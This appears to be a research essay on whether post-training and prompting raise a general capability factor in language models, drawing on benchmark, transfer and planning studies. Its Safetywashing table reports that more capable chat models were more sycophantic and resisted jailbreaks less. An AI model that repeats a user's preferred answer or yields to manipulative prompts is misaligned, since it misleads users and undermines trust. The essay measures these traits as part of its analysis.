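In *Score gains on g-loaded tests* (2007), te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier combined 64 studies in which a total of 26,990 people took the same tests twice. The subtests that depended most on general ability improved least, with a correlation of −1.00 between a subtest's g loading and its score gain. The researchers concluded that none of the improvement was in general ability. Noisy measurements rarely correlate perfectly, so corrections for error probably contributed to the exact figure.

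The Flynn effect is the rise in IQ scores from one generation to the next. *Is the Flynn effect on g?* (te Nijenhuis and van der Flier, 2013) reports a correlation of −0.38 between loadings and these generational gains, from eleven samples with 16,663 people. That is much weaker than the retest result, but it is still negative, and a rise in general ability would produce a positive correlation.

The method has serious flaws. In the example of three benchmarks with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the gains of 0.60, 0.05 and 0 came mostly from a specific effect, but they correlate at 0.69 with the loadings, which looks like decent support for a general improvement. Gains of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.62 correlate at −1 with the loadings, although all three benchmarks rose by at least half a standard deviation. A correlation ignores the average size of the gains, which is most of what we want to know about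 co-elicitation.

IQ batteries also have few subtests. With eleven subtests, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about −0.14 to 0.85. Combining many studies reduces the random error but doesn't fix the problem with averages.

A better method estimates the change in general ability and then tests each subtest for gains beyond it. *To g or Not to g?* does this for the Flynn effect in children aged 7 to 15. A model in which only general ability rose fit the data reasonably well. When the researchers allowed for direct effects on each subtest, eight of the eleven departed modestly from its predictions. The simpler model predicted too little improvement on visual and practical subtests and too much on verbal ones. Most of the change was still consistent with a general rise, which the method of correlated vectors could easily have missed.

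Deliberate training is closer to what developers do than retaking a test is. *We Can Boost IQ* revisits a training experiment by Kvashchev that measured its results with 28 tests, many more than most such studies use. The training raised fluid ability (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallized ability (acquired knowledge) by about the same amount. Gains varied among the tests of fluid ability, perhaps because some depended more on visual perception. Of the results in these human studies, the similar gains in the two abilities are the closest to co-elicitation. They don't show that one underlying ability was responsible, because a broad enough course could have taught both.

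*Seven Pervasive Statistical Flaws in Cognitive Training Interventions* explains why researchers can't detect transfer by checking whether the people who improved most on the trained task also improved most on another, as some try to do. If three people gain 4, 6 and 8 points on the trained task and each gains 5 points on the other, training has transferred, but the gains don't correlate. If their scores on the other task instead change by −2, 0 and 2 points, the gains correlate perfectly, but the average improvement on that task is zero.

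The same mistake is possible with language models. If the models that gained most in mathematics after post-training also gained most in persuasion, that wouldn't show that post-training improves persuasion. An average increase in persuasion would show it, provided that copies of the models without the post-training didn't change.

### Correlating a new test with general capability

Researchers can also run a check that takes much less work and doesn't require changing any model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used it in *Safetywashing* to test whether AI safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. They standardized scores on twelve capability benchmarks and used the first principal component to give each model a capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between that score and each safety benchmark. The component accounted for 70.8% of the variance in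 these capability benchmark scores among 26 chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models, which have had only pretraining.

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average among the chat models. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 0.40 as low. These are some of their results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
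| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of replies in a conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of demographic groups | 0.33 |
| Resistance to human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite manipulative prompts | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

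Higher scores mean safer behavior on all six, so the more capable models were more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues suggest a possible distinction between knowledge and propensities, meaning how a model tends to behave. They caution against relying on it without measurement, because they found that plausible arguments predicted the correlations poorly. The distinction still matters for persuasion and self-modeling. For example, how well a model can persuade people and how often it tries to could relate to general capability in opposite ways.

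Researchers could apply the same procedure to a persuasion or self-modeling test. The resulting correlation would help estimate the test's loading on the general factor, and therefore how much to expect scores to rise if elicitation acts through that factor. If the correlation were near zero, the single-ability explanation would give little reason to expect scores on that test to rise along with others. The estimate would be rough, because with 26 models, a correlation of 0.62 (the result for Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes) is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.8.

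Correlating scores across models can't show whether elicitation raises two abilities together, since each model appears in the calculation only once. Some of the correlation may also come from training compute. Among the models whose compute Ren and colleagues could estimate, compute predicted many safety scores about as well as the capability score did, with correlations of 0.82 for ETHICS and 0.80 for MT-Bench. Changing a prompt doesn't alter pretraining compute, so a correlation that comes from compute is no reason to expect a better prompt to raise both abilities.

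A low or negative correlation doesn't rule out joint gains either. More capable models were more sycophantic in this sample, but a developer could use one round of post-training to improve a model's reasoning and reduce its sycophancy.

Ren and colleagues' analysis of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, has a clear example of a measure that behaves differently between and within models. The Brier score, a common measure of error in probability estimates, is the sum of two parts:

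$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{(p - c)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{p(1 - p)}_{\text{refinement}}$$

This version is for a model that always reports the same confidence *c* and is right a fraction *p* of the time. Lower scores are better. A poorly calibrated model can score better than a perfectly calibrated one if it is more accurate. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time but reports 70% confidence is poorly calibrated, and its score is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13.

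Across the chat models, performance on the Brier score correlated at 0.955 with accuracy, so the two measured almost the same thing. Calibration error alone correlated with accuracy at only 0.20. The Brier score can still be useful within one model. If the second model's confidence is corrected to 90% and its answers stay the same, its score falls from 0.13 to 0.09, entirely because of better calibration.

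Adjusting a single model's confidence can improve its Brier score, used here to measure self-modeling, without changing its accuracy. A researcher who saw only the leaderboard would miss this and conclude from the Brier score that knowing the limits of one's knowledge comes with general capability.

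## What post-training does to general and specific factors

If post-training works only through the general factor, it should raise each benchmark in proportion to its loading on that factor and leave the specific factors unchanged. Hardy and colleagues provide a first test with their data from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They used their preferred bifactor structure to estimate how each factor varies with a model's size and type of post-training.

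### Estimates from the Open LLM Leaderboard

The method is latent regression, mentioned in the previous section. For model *i* and factor *d*, a simplified version is

$$\theta_{id} = \alpha_d + \beta_d x_i + \gamma_d w_i + u_{c(i),d} + \varepsilon_{id}$$

Here θ is the model's position on the factor and *x* is the base-10 logarithm of its parameter count, so β<sub>d</sub> is the difference in θ associated with ten times as many parameters. The leaderboard label *w* is 1 if the model belongs to a given category and 0 otherwise. The term *u* is a separate effect for each contributor, which corrects for near-copies, and the last term is the residual.

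The chat-template flag is the most informative label. A chat template is a fixed format that marks where a user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Models usually learn it during instruction tuning, and Hardy and colleagues name the flag after both the template and the tuning. The table gives their estimates in units of roughly one standard deviation, with each estimate's reliability in parentheses.

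| Factor | Ten times as many parameters | Chat template or instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| General | +1.05 (0.97) | −0.22 (0.86) |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | −0.08 (0.39) | +1.82 (0.99) |
| Mathematics (MATH) | +0.13 (0.18) | +0.29 (0.86) |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro, a harder MMLU) | +0.52 (0.57) | +0.08 (0.19) |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | +0.07 (0.20) | −0.66 (0.44) |
| Mixed hard tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | −0.05 (0.05) | −0.03 (0.05) |
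| Soft reasoning (MuSR) | +0.04 (0.07) | −1.03 (0.47) |

The effect of model size comes close to the predicted pattern. Larger models score much higher than smaller ones on the general factor but barely differ from them on five of the six specific factors. The exception is knowledge, probably because a larger model can store more facts.

The chat-template flag has nearly the opposite pattern, with a small negative estimate on the general factor and large estimates, some positive and some negative, on specific factors. Suppose each benchmark loads 0.69 on the general factor and 0.57 on its own specific factor, as in the earlier example with mathematics and programming. Models with the flag would then score 0.89 standard deviations higher on instruction following (0.69 × (−0.22) + 0.57 × 1.82) and 0.74 lower on soft reasoning.

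Of the two largest estimates, the one for instruction following is more reliable than the one for soft reasoning. Hardy and colleagues repeated the regression on 500 random samples of questions, and an estimate's reliability is lower the more it varies between samples. For instruction following, a reliability of 0.99 implies that the estimate typically varied by about 0.2 around its average of 1.82. For soft reasoning, a reliability of 0.47 implies a variation of about 1.1 around −1.03, so many samples would have shown little or no deficit. Hardy and colleagues suggest that there may be an "alignment tax", in which training models to follow instructions weakens flexible reasoning, but the data are too noisy to confirm this.

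Their analysis of whole-benchmark scores gives firmer evidence that the effect of post-training is mostly specific. They divided the variance in scores among several sources, and separated differences that affect all six benchmarks alike from those that depend on the benchmark. One source, "deployment", covers the type of tuning, the chat template, merging and numerical precision.

| Source of differences | Same on all benchmarks | Depends on the benchmark |
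|---|---|---|
| Contributor | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Architecture | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| Deployment | 1.9% | 4.9% |

Deployment is the only one of the three where the benchmark-dependent part is larger. The contrast is sharper after adjusting for model size (1.1% against 4.6%). But there are only six benchmarks, so instruction following alone may account for much of this.

### The comparison group and the problem of cause

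Each category's estimate is a difference from a comparison group. For the chat-template flag, that group is the models without the flag. Hardy and colleagues don't name the comparison group for model type, but they distinguish seven types and report estimates for five, so it must come from the other two.

All five reported model types have negative estimates on the general factor, from −0.65 for merged models to −1.51 for models with continued pretraining. Chat models have a higher estimate (−1.05) than models with only pretraining (−1.19), so the negative estimate for chat models is not evidence that chat tuning reduces general ability.

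Subtracting the pretrained-only estimate from the chat estimate removes the unknown group from the comparison. Chat models are 0.14 above pretrained-only models on the general factor, and adding the chat template's −0.22 gives −0.08. The same sum is +1.84 for instruction following and −1.21 for soft reasoning. Chat models with a template therefore have about the same general ability as pretrained-only models without one, and far better instruction following. These differences have no published margins of error, and the sum assumes that the chat and template labels don't interact.

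These results don't establish what post-training does to a model. For example, models with continued pretraining score 0.32 lower on the general factor than pretrained-only models. Further training on narrow text might have damaged them, but their developers might also have started from weaker models or worked on a language that the benchmarks don't cover. The regression doesn't include each model's score before the further training, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

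The regression also omits release date, so if chat templates became more common as pretraining improved, the template estimate would include some of that improvement. The labels are unreliable too, and Hardy and colleagues warn against reading the estimates causally. The template estimate may also partly reflect how the test was run, since a model that learned to follow instructions inside a template may follow them less well without one.

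### Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone

An experiment that trains several copies of one base model in different ways avoids most of these problems. The copies have the same pretraining, parameter count and release date, so those can't explain the differences between them.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, using Qwen3-14B-Base and a set of mathematics problems. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward was for a correct final answer. They trained another copy with supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions, including the reasoning, from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The table shows most of the results, with changes in percentage points.

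| Benchmark | Base score | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0% | +42.7 | +39.0 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 60.4% | +27.4 | +24.6 |
| OlympiadBench (harder mathematics) | 27.9% | +5.9 | −2.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6% | +15.1 | +13.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | +10.9 | −7.8 |
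| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6% | +2.6 | −2.8 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0% | +18.2 | −8.3 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7% | +6.3 | −29.5 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 69.2% | +0.8 | −26.9 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented claims) | 35.7% | +5.0 | −33.4 |

The study trained two copies of the same base model on the same mathematics problems, one with reinforcement learning and the other with supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning raised scores on all twelve benchmarks, while supervised fine-tuning lowered scores on seven of them. The two copies improved by similar amounts on AIME and MATH500, but they ended up 28 points apart on instruction following and 38 points apart on HaluEval. A gain in mathematics is therefore not enough to predict how other abilities will change.

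Huan and colleagues found a similar contrast among more than 20 publicly available reasoning models. They attribute it to how much each method changes a model. The model's word choices and internal activity changed less after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. Many of the words that reinforcement learning made more likely on mathematics problems were logical connectives such as "but" and "so". The comparison doesn't isolate the learning method, because the supervised copy of the model imitated another model's writing, while the reinforcement learning copy learned from its own.

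The size of the transfer is hard to judge from the paper's summary figures. Its transferability index divides the average *relative* gain outside mathematics by the average relative gain in mathematics, so a benchmark with a very low base score can dominate it. For other reasoning tasks, the index is about 84 when calculated from the published scores, though the paper reports 79.6. Removing one planning test, on which the base model scored 10.7%, lowers it to about 15. The paper also reports an average score of 60.0% on these tasks after reinforcement learning, but the four scores average 51.0%.

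The base model scored 10% on simple questions about a passage, which also suggests that it often failed to produce a usable answer. Some of the gains may therefore come from better formatting.

### Changing the training questions and the reward

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the subject of the training questions separately from the kind of reward. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, each on 5,000 prompts. Some copies got rewards from a checker that compares the final answer with the correct one. Others got them from a reward model, which is trained on human preferences and rates the whole response without seeing the correct answer.

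| Benchmark | Base score | Mathematics prompts, checker | Mostly science questions from the web, checker | Chat prompts, reward model | Supervised fine-tuning on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 71.6% | +8.2 | +6.0 | +7.6 | −5.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.7% | +2.6 | +3.7 | +4.9 | −9.4 |
| AIME, 2024 to 2026 | 7.7% | +6.6 | +4.4 | +4.0 | +7.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5% | +24.4 | +25.7 | +23.8 | +3.7 |
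| MBPP (programming) | 44.1% | +17.0 | +18.1 | +12.3 | +5.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 43.4% | 0.0 | −4.5 | +5.6 | −33.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | 4.3% | +25.6 | +30.8 | +56.9 | +0.9 |
| Arena-Hard (conversation) | 26.5% | +37.7 | +39.4 | +52.9 | −1.0 |

On mathematics and programming benchmarks, the subject of the training prompts made surprisingly little difference. Training on chat prompts raised MATH500 scores almost as much as training on mathematics prompts did, and the mathematics prompts raised HumanEval scores by 24 points although they contained almost no programming.

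We can use these results to test the proportional-gains prediction without knowing any loadings. The copy trained on mathematics and the copy trained on chat made nearly equal gains on MATH500 and HumanEval. If only the general factor had changed, it would have changed by about the same amount in both copies, and their scores on every other benchmark should also match. But their AlpacaEval 2 scores differ by 31 points, so at least one copy must have changed in some more specific way.

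The most natural interpretation is that post-training produces a common gain, plus a gain in conversation that depends on the type of training. Another language model scores the conversation benchmarks, so writing style could account for some of the difference. On Arena-Hard, chat training still led to a higher score than mathematics training after adjustment for length and formatting (77.0% compared with 62.8%). The gap could still be inflated if the judge and the reward model favor the same kinds of answers.

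The common gain looks like elicitation, which should take less data than teaching a model something new. Yin and colleagues found that training on only 1,000 prompts produced most of the gain in mathematics and programming, while conversation kept improving with more chat prompts.

Better formatting explains little of the gain on MATH500. Only 1.8% of the base model's answers were correctly reasoned but badly formatted, and reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to between 19.6% and 21.6%. Format may matter more for the programming gains, because a base model that has never learned to hold a conversation could lose many points on a programming test given in a chat format.

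The GPQA results are the least reliable in the table. The benchmark has 198 questions, so a difference of about 5 points between two copies could be due to chance. When Yin and colleagues repeated the chat training with smaller reward models, the GPQA score ended slightly below the base score instead of 5.6 points above it. The fall to 10.1% after supervised fine-tuning is too large to be chance, but 10.1% is also well below the 25% that guessing would give. That copy must often have failed to give an answer the scorer could read, so its knowledge of science may have changed much less than its score.

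### Where transfer stops

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, tested a wider range of subjects. They trained 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base models on 3,000 examples from one domain at a time:

- mathematics
- programming
- science
- logic puzzles
- simulation, which means predicting a program's output without running it
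- questions about tables

Models improved at mathematics, programming and science after training in other domains, but improved at logic, simulation and tables mainly after training in those same domains. Cheng and colleagues think pretraining explains the difference, since the web contains a great deal of mathematics, code and science. A model would then already have those skills, and almost any reasoning practice could bring them out, but it would have to be taught less familiar ones.

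Difficulty also explains part of the pattern. Within mathematics and programming, the easier benchmarks gained most from training on other domains, while AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench gained much less. ARC-AGI, where base scores were lowest, gained almost nothing, perhaps because of the same floor effect as on FrontierMath.

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether training had added anything new by sampling many answers to the same question. They measured pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version at 64 attempts, which suggests that training mostly made the model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach. The base model did not catch up on zebra puzzles, which are logic puzzles in which clues determine who owns what. Training therefore seems to have taught this model to solve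 the puzzles but only elicited its ability in mathematics, which had improved with training in other subjects. We would expect this if co-elicitation were limited to skills already in the model.

The puzzle scores may overstate the gap in reasoning between the models. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on all six domains scored 39.4%, while three models trained from the same base on mathematics or general science scored 1% or less. Because scoring gave partial credit, even a randomly completed puzzle should usually earn something. Scores that close to zero suggest that those three models often failed to give answers in the expected form.

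Harder training material can reduce transfer. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on only the more difficult mathematics problems, it scored 5.9 points higher on AIME 2024 than a model trained on the full range, but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval and 3.0 points lower on a benchmark on tables. The HumanEval score fell sharply after about 100 training steps.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports a similar imbalance across four domains. The researchers calculated a guaranteed minimum accuracy for each specialist model in the three domains it was not trained on. Nine of the twelve pairs of training and test domains improved on the base model. Training on mathematics helped in all three other domains, most of all in general reasoning, where the gain was 25.9 points. The worst pair was training on SQL, a language for database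 queries, and testing on mathematics. Because these figures are guaranteed minimums, the gaps between actual scores could be larger or smaller.

Training on several domains together is a poor way to study transfer. Cheng and colleagues found that training on all six domains together matched or exceeded training on each one separately, but the combined training included every domain used in testing. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) uses a stricter design, training AI agents in one text-based environment at a time and testing them only in the others.

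Most of this evidence comes from Qwen base models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which Qwen models improved even with random or incorrect rewards, while other model families improved much less. Some of the broad gains above may therefore depend on Qwen's pretraining data. A frontier model that has already had extensive post-training may also have fewer easy gains left.

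### Forecasting gains from prompting

Training changes a model's parameters, so even a controlled experiment can mix elicitation with teaching. A new prompt leaves the parameters unchanged. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) is an early study that uses prompting, and it predates reasoning models such as o1.

Ruan and colleagues collected scores for 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. The first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three for about 97%. The 97% figure is less striking than it seems, because three components would cover at least 37.5% even if all eight benchmarks were unrelated. They describe the three components as general capability, reasoning and programming.

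Their forecasts use an S-curve. If *S*<sub>1</sub>, *S*<sub>2</sub> and *S*<sub>3</sub> are a model's values on the three components, its accuracy *a* on another test follows

$$\log\frac{a}{1-a} = \beta_1 S_1 + \beta_2 S_2 + \beta_3 S_3 + \alpha$$

Ruan and colleagues fitted this curve separately for each way of prompting models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. In one condition, the prompt contained a few examples and models answered directly. In another, chain-of-thought prompting, it contained eight examples with written reasoning. A third, self-consistency, combined the final answers from five separate chains of reasoning. The forecast gain from a technique is the distance between two of these curves.

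Suppose that, for a model with capability *S*, the right-hand side of the equation is *S* − 3 for direct answers and 1.5*S* − 3 with chain of thought. A model at *S* = 0 scores 4.7% either way, so chain of thought looks useless. At *S* = 2, the model scores 27% with direct answers and 50% with chain of thought. The gain depends on how capable the model already is, so the general factor can help predict the gain.

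To test this, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B, then predicted the scores of the 30 models trained with more. They left GSM8K out of the components so that GSM8K scores would not be used to predict themselves. The forecasts were close to the actual scores and more accurate than forecasts based on parameter count or training compute. Chain of thought improved more with capability than self-consistency did.

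They had also published forecasts for future models, and in September 2024 they checked these against 20 new ones, including Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts for tasks such as three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words held up well. The names of the components deserve more caution. Hardy and colleagues point to a later analysis by Polo and colleagues, in which a skill labeled "general knowledge" mattered eight times as much for WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, as for MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge.

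These forecasts show which models gain most on one benchmark, but not whether one model gains on many benchmarks at once (co-elicitation). A technique could predictably improve strong models' performance on word problems without improving their knowledge of history.

GSM8K scores depended more heavily on MMLU and HumanEval with chain of thought than with direct answers. This matters for the proportional-gains prediction, which keeps each benchmark's loading fixed before and after elicitation. If the technique changes what a benchmark depends on, no fixed loading can give the right gain.

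### Reasoning effort and scaffolds

The cleanest test would be to run one model at several reasoning settings on many benchmarks and compare the gains with each benchmark's loading. None of the studies discussed so far does this. Epoch AI's results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without extended reasoning are a start, but they cover two mathematics benchmarks, so they can't show whether an improvement is general or specific to mathematics.

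Public leaderboards contain some of the necessary data. Zhu's 96 configurations with complete scores came from 89 base models, which leaves only seven extra settings for comparisons within the same model. Twelve benchmarks are also too few to estimate the correlation between loadings and gains reliably. Researchers would do better to run perhaps twenty models at two settings on all twelve benchmarks, adjust the scores for saturation, and estimate the changes in the general and specific factors directly.

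Scaffolds are harder to compare because many suit only certain tasks. A scaffold that runs the model's code doesn't help on a multiple-choice history test. Combining the answers from five attempts works when the answer is a number, but it's unclear how to do the same for a conversation. A benchmark can therefore have a high loading on the general factor and still gain nothing from a scaffold.

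## Whether planning rises with general capability

Formal planning tests require a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. If a truck and a package are in Paris and the package has to reach London, a valid plan is to load the package, drive to London and unload it. Driving before loading would fail because the package would stay in Paris. A program can check a plan by simulating each step, so the score doesn't depend on a grader's judgment.

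Long tasks require more than planning. Someone repairing a large piece of software has to use tools, remember what has already failed and recover from mistakes, and may discover the real problem only halfway through. A formal planning problem, by contrast, lists every possible action and its effects in advance. A model could therefore plan very well and still do badly on long tasks, or get better at long tasks without getting better at planning.

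### PlanBench and the first reasoning models

The usual early test was Blocksworld, in which the model rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a set of 600 problems with at most five blocks each. GPT-3 and InstructGPT solved none of the five-block problems. GPT-4 later fell short on most of the Blocksworld tests in *PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark from the same project.

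Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules of Blocksworld but replaces words such as "stack" with unrelated ones. A harder variant uses random strings. A model should do worse on these than on the original if it relies on familiar phrases rather than the rules.

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, according to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024). It solved 52.8% of the Mystery version, where earlier models had solved a few percent, and 37.3% of the version with random strings, where they had solved none. Its scores also fell quickly on a set of 110 harder problems with ordinary names.

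These results compare o1 with other models. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), a first look at o1 written a week after its release, puts it in a separate class of "large reasoning models" because its design was unknown and seemed fundamentally different. We therefore can't attribute the jump to better elicitation of an existing model.

### Frontier models on new planning problems

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, set much harder problems. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, including sliding crates in a warehouse and routing elevators. Some of the Blocksworld tasks had hundreds of blocks. The models had no tools. The researchers also made a renamed version of the tasks, in which they replaced every name with a random string.

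| System | Standard tasks solved (of 360) | Renamed tasks solved | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 161 | 142 | 12% |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (reasoning) | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (reasoning) | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planning software) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

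Release date doesn't explain the gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models. GPT-4.1 came out about three months after DeepSeek-R1 but solved an eighth as many standard tasks. Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's large improvement over GPT-4.1 to training for problems that require reasoning. This is plausible, but the two models may differ in many other ways.

The models rank in the same order on standard and renamed tasks, but higher-ranked models do not always lose less when the names change. GPT-5 solved more tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro in both versions but lost twice as large a share.

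Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognized the domain despite the random names. In its written reasoning, for example, it identified Sokoban from the layout of the grid. Memory of similar puzzles could have helped in the four domains it recognized, but recognition probably explains little of its overall result, because it lost 7 of 104 solved tasks in those domains and 7 of 141 in the other four.

Planning scores also vary a lot by domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner, in four domains and lost to it in the other four. Gemini solved every task in one domain but only 16 of 45 in Rovers, where another conventional planner solved 34. Planning may therefore include several skills that don't improve at the same rate.

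Epoch AI puts Gemini 3 Pro at 153.1 on the ECI, about 3 points above GPT-5. Fitting the ECI's S-curve to the two models' planning scores gives a slope of about 0.11 on standard tasks and 0.19 on renamed ones. Both are between the slopes of WeirdML (0.08) and ARC-AGI (0.21), so planning seems to rise with the index about as fast as other benchmarks do. But this is a rough comparison based on only two models, whose settings may differ between the two sources. Given sampling error alone, the slope on standard tasks could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.2.

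### Planning in the same model

Several planning scaffolds do allow a comparison within one model. *PlanU* (2025) compares four methods on Blocksworld:

- chain of thought
- tree of thoughts, which explores several lines of reasoning
- RAP, which uses the model to predict the results of actions while searching for a plan
- PlanU, which is designed for planning when outcomes are uncertain

Each method beat the one before it on all three smaller models tested. PlanU also did best on larger models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

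These results show that elicitation can improve planning without changing a model's parameters. They cover only Blocksworld, so they provide no evidence that elicitation raises several abilities at once.

Scaffolds also make it harder to tell how much of the planning the model does. *GenePlan* (2026) uses GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to write planning programs, which an evolutionary procedure then improves. On a scale where 1 matches the best reference plan, the resulting plans averaged 0.91, compared with 0.93 for a conventional planner with a 30-minute limit. Models of that generation planned poorly on their own, so much of the performance probably comes from the repeated testing and selection.

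Even the effect of renaming depends on the setup, so a large loss from it is not a fixed property of a model. Removing meaningful names severely impaired the programs in *GenePlan*. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) also had models write programs, but found that meaningless symbols sometimes led to better planning.

Huan and colleagues' experiment with training on mathematics alone provides the most direct evidence on whether abilities improve together. After reinforcement learning, the model's score on a planning test rose from 10.7% to about 65%, judging from the published averages, a larger gain than on any other benchmark outside mathematics. Better formatting may account for some of the gain, but the experiment compares the same model before and after training, and planning was not a training target.

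### Time horizons and capability scores

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures performance on longer tasks with time horizons. It records how long human experts take on each task, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks by the time experts need for them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster.

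The tasks used to measure time horizons are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, attributes longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Horizons also depend on abilities that have little to do with planning. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for its usual tasks, partly because models perceive the screen poorly.

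*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests how well general capability predicts these horizons. The researchers fitted a straight line between capability scores and the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the models, and checked it on the rest. The result was

$$\text{horizon in minutes} = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

where *C* is the capability score on the paper's original scale. The table applies the formula to four models, some of which may have helped to fit it.

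| Model | Capability score | Horizon from the formula | Horizon measured by METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 minutes | 80 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 90 to 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 137 minutes |

Capability explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon (*R*² = 0.85). GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath explained 97%, but that fit included only about ten models.

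The main comparison is also small. It covers about 26 models, which leaves around ten for the check. If we treat 0.85 as an ordinary squared correlation, a sample of ten is compatible with a true value from about 0.49 to 0.96.

Capability and log horizon also both rise steadily over time. An *R*² of 0.85 corresponds to a correlation of 0.92, but if each measure correlated at 0.9 with release date, adjusting for date would reduce that to 0.58. The paper doesn't report this adjustment, so the published fit is poor evidence about models released in the same month. A strong model can also fall far from the trend. According to the forum user tdko, METR measured Gemini 2.5 Pro's horizon at 39 minutes, less than half that of o3.

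Growth in time horizons seems to have accelerated somewhat less than growth in general capability when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI estimates that growth in the ECI accelerated by 90% in April 2024 and growth in horizons by 40% in October 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the acceleration in horizons at about 75%, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

### Whether long tasks need a separate ability

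Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI systems than tasks taking 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily again beyond 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a straight line between capability and log horizon does not capture the relationship.

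Nguyen and Fithian's results also provide a test for a separate long-task ability. METR's original method fits each system its own curve, so success rates can fall more steeply with task length for some systems than for others. A simpler version gives every system the same steepness and lets only overall ability vary. They found that this version predicted withheld results better on eleven of twelve measures.

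If some systems were especially good at staying on course during long tasks, we would expect the separate curves to do better than one number per system. They did worse, so one number seems to be enough, at least for software tasks. However, the data may have been too limited to estimate the separate curves well, so a modest long-task ability could still exist. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* makes a related criticism, that a model's time horizon may add little to its plain accuracy.

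### Predictions beyond 16 hours

A 2026 analysis, *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, found an even closer fit, with an *R*² above 0.99, using Anthropic's version of the index, which adds the company's internal benchmarks. The models appear to be mostly or entirely Anthropic's own, which would remove differences between developers and make a close fit easier to get.

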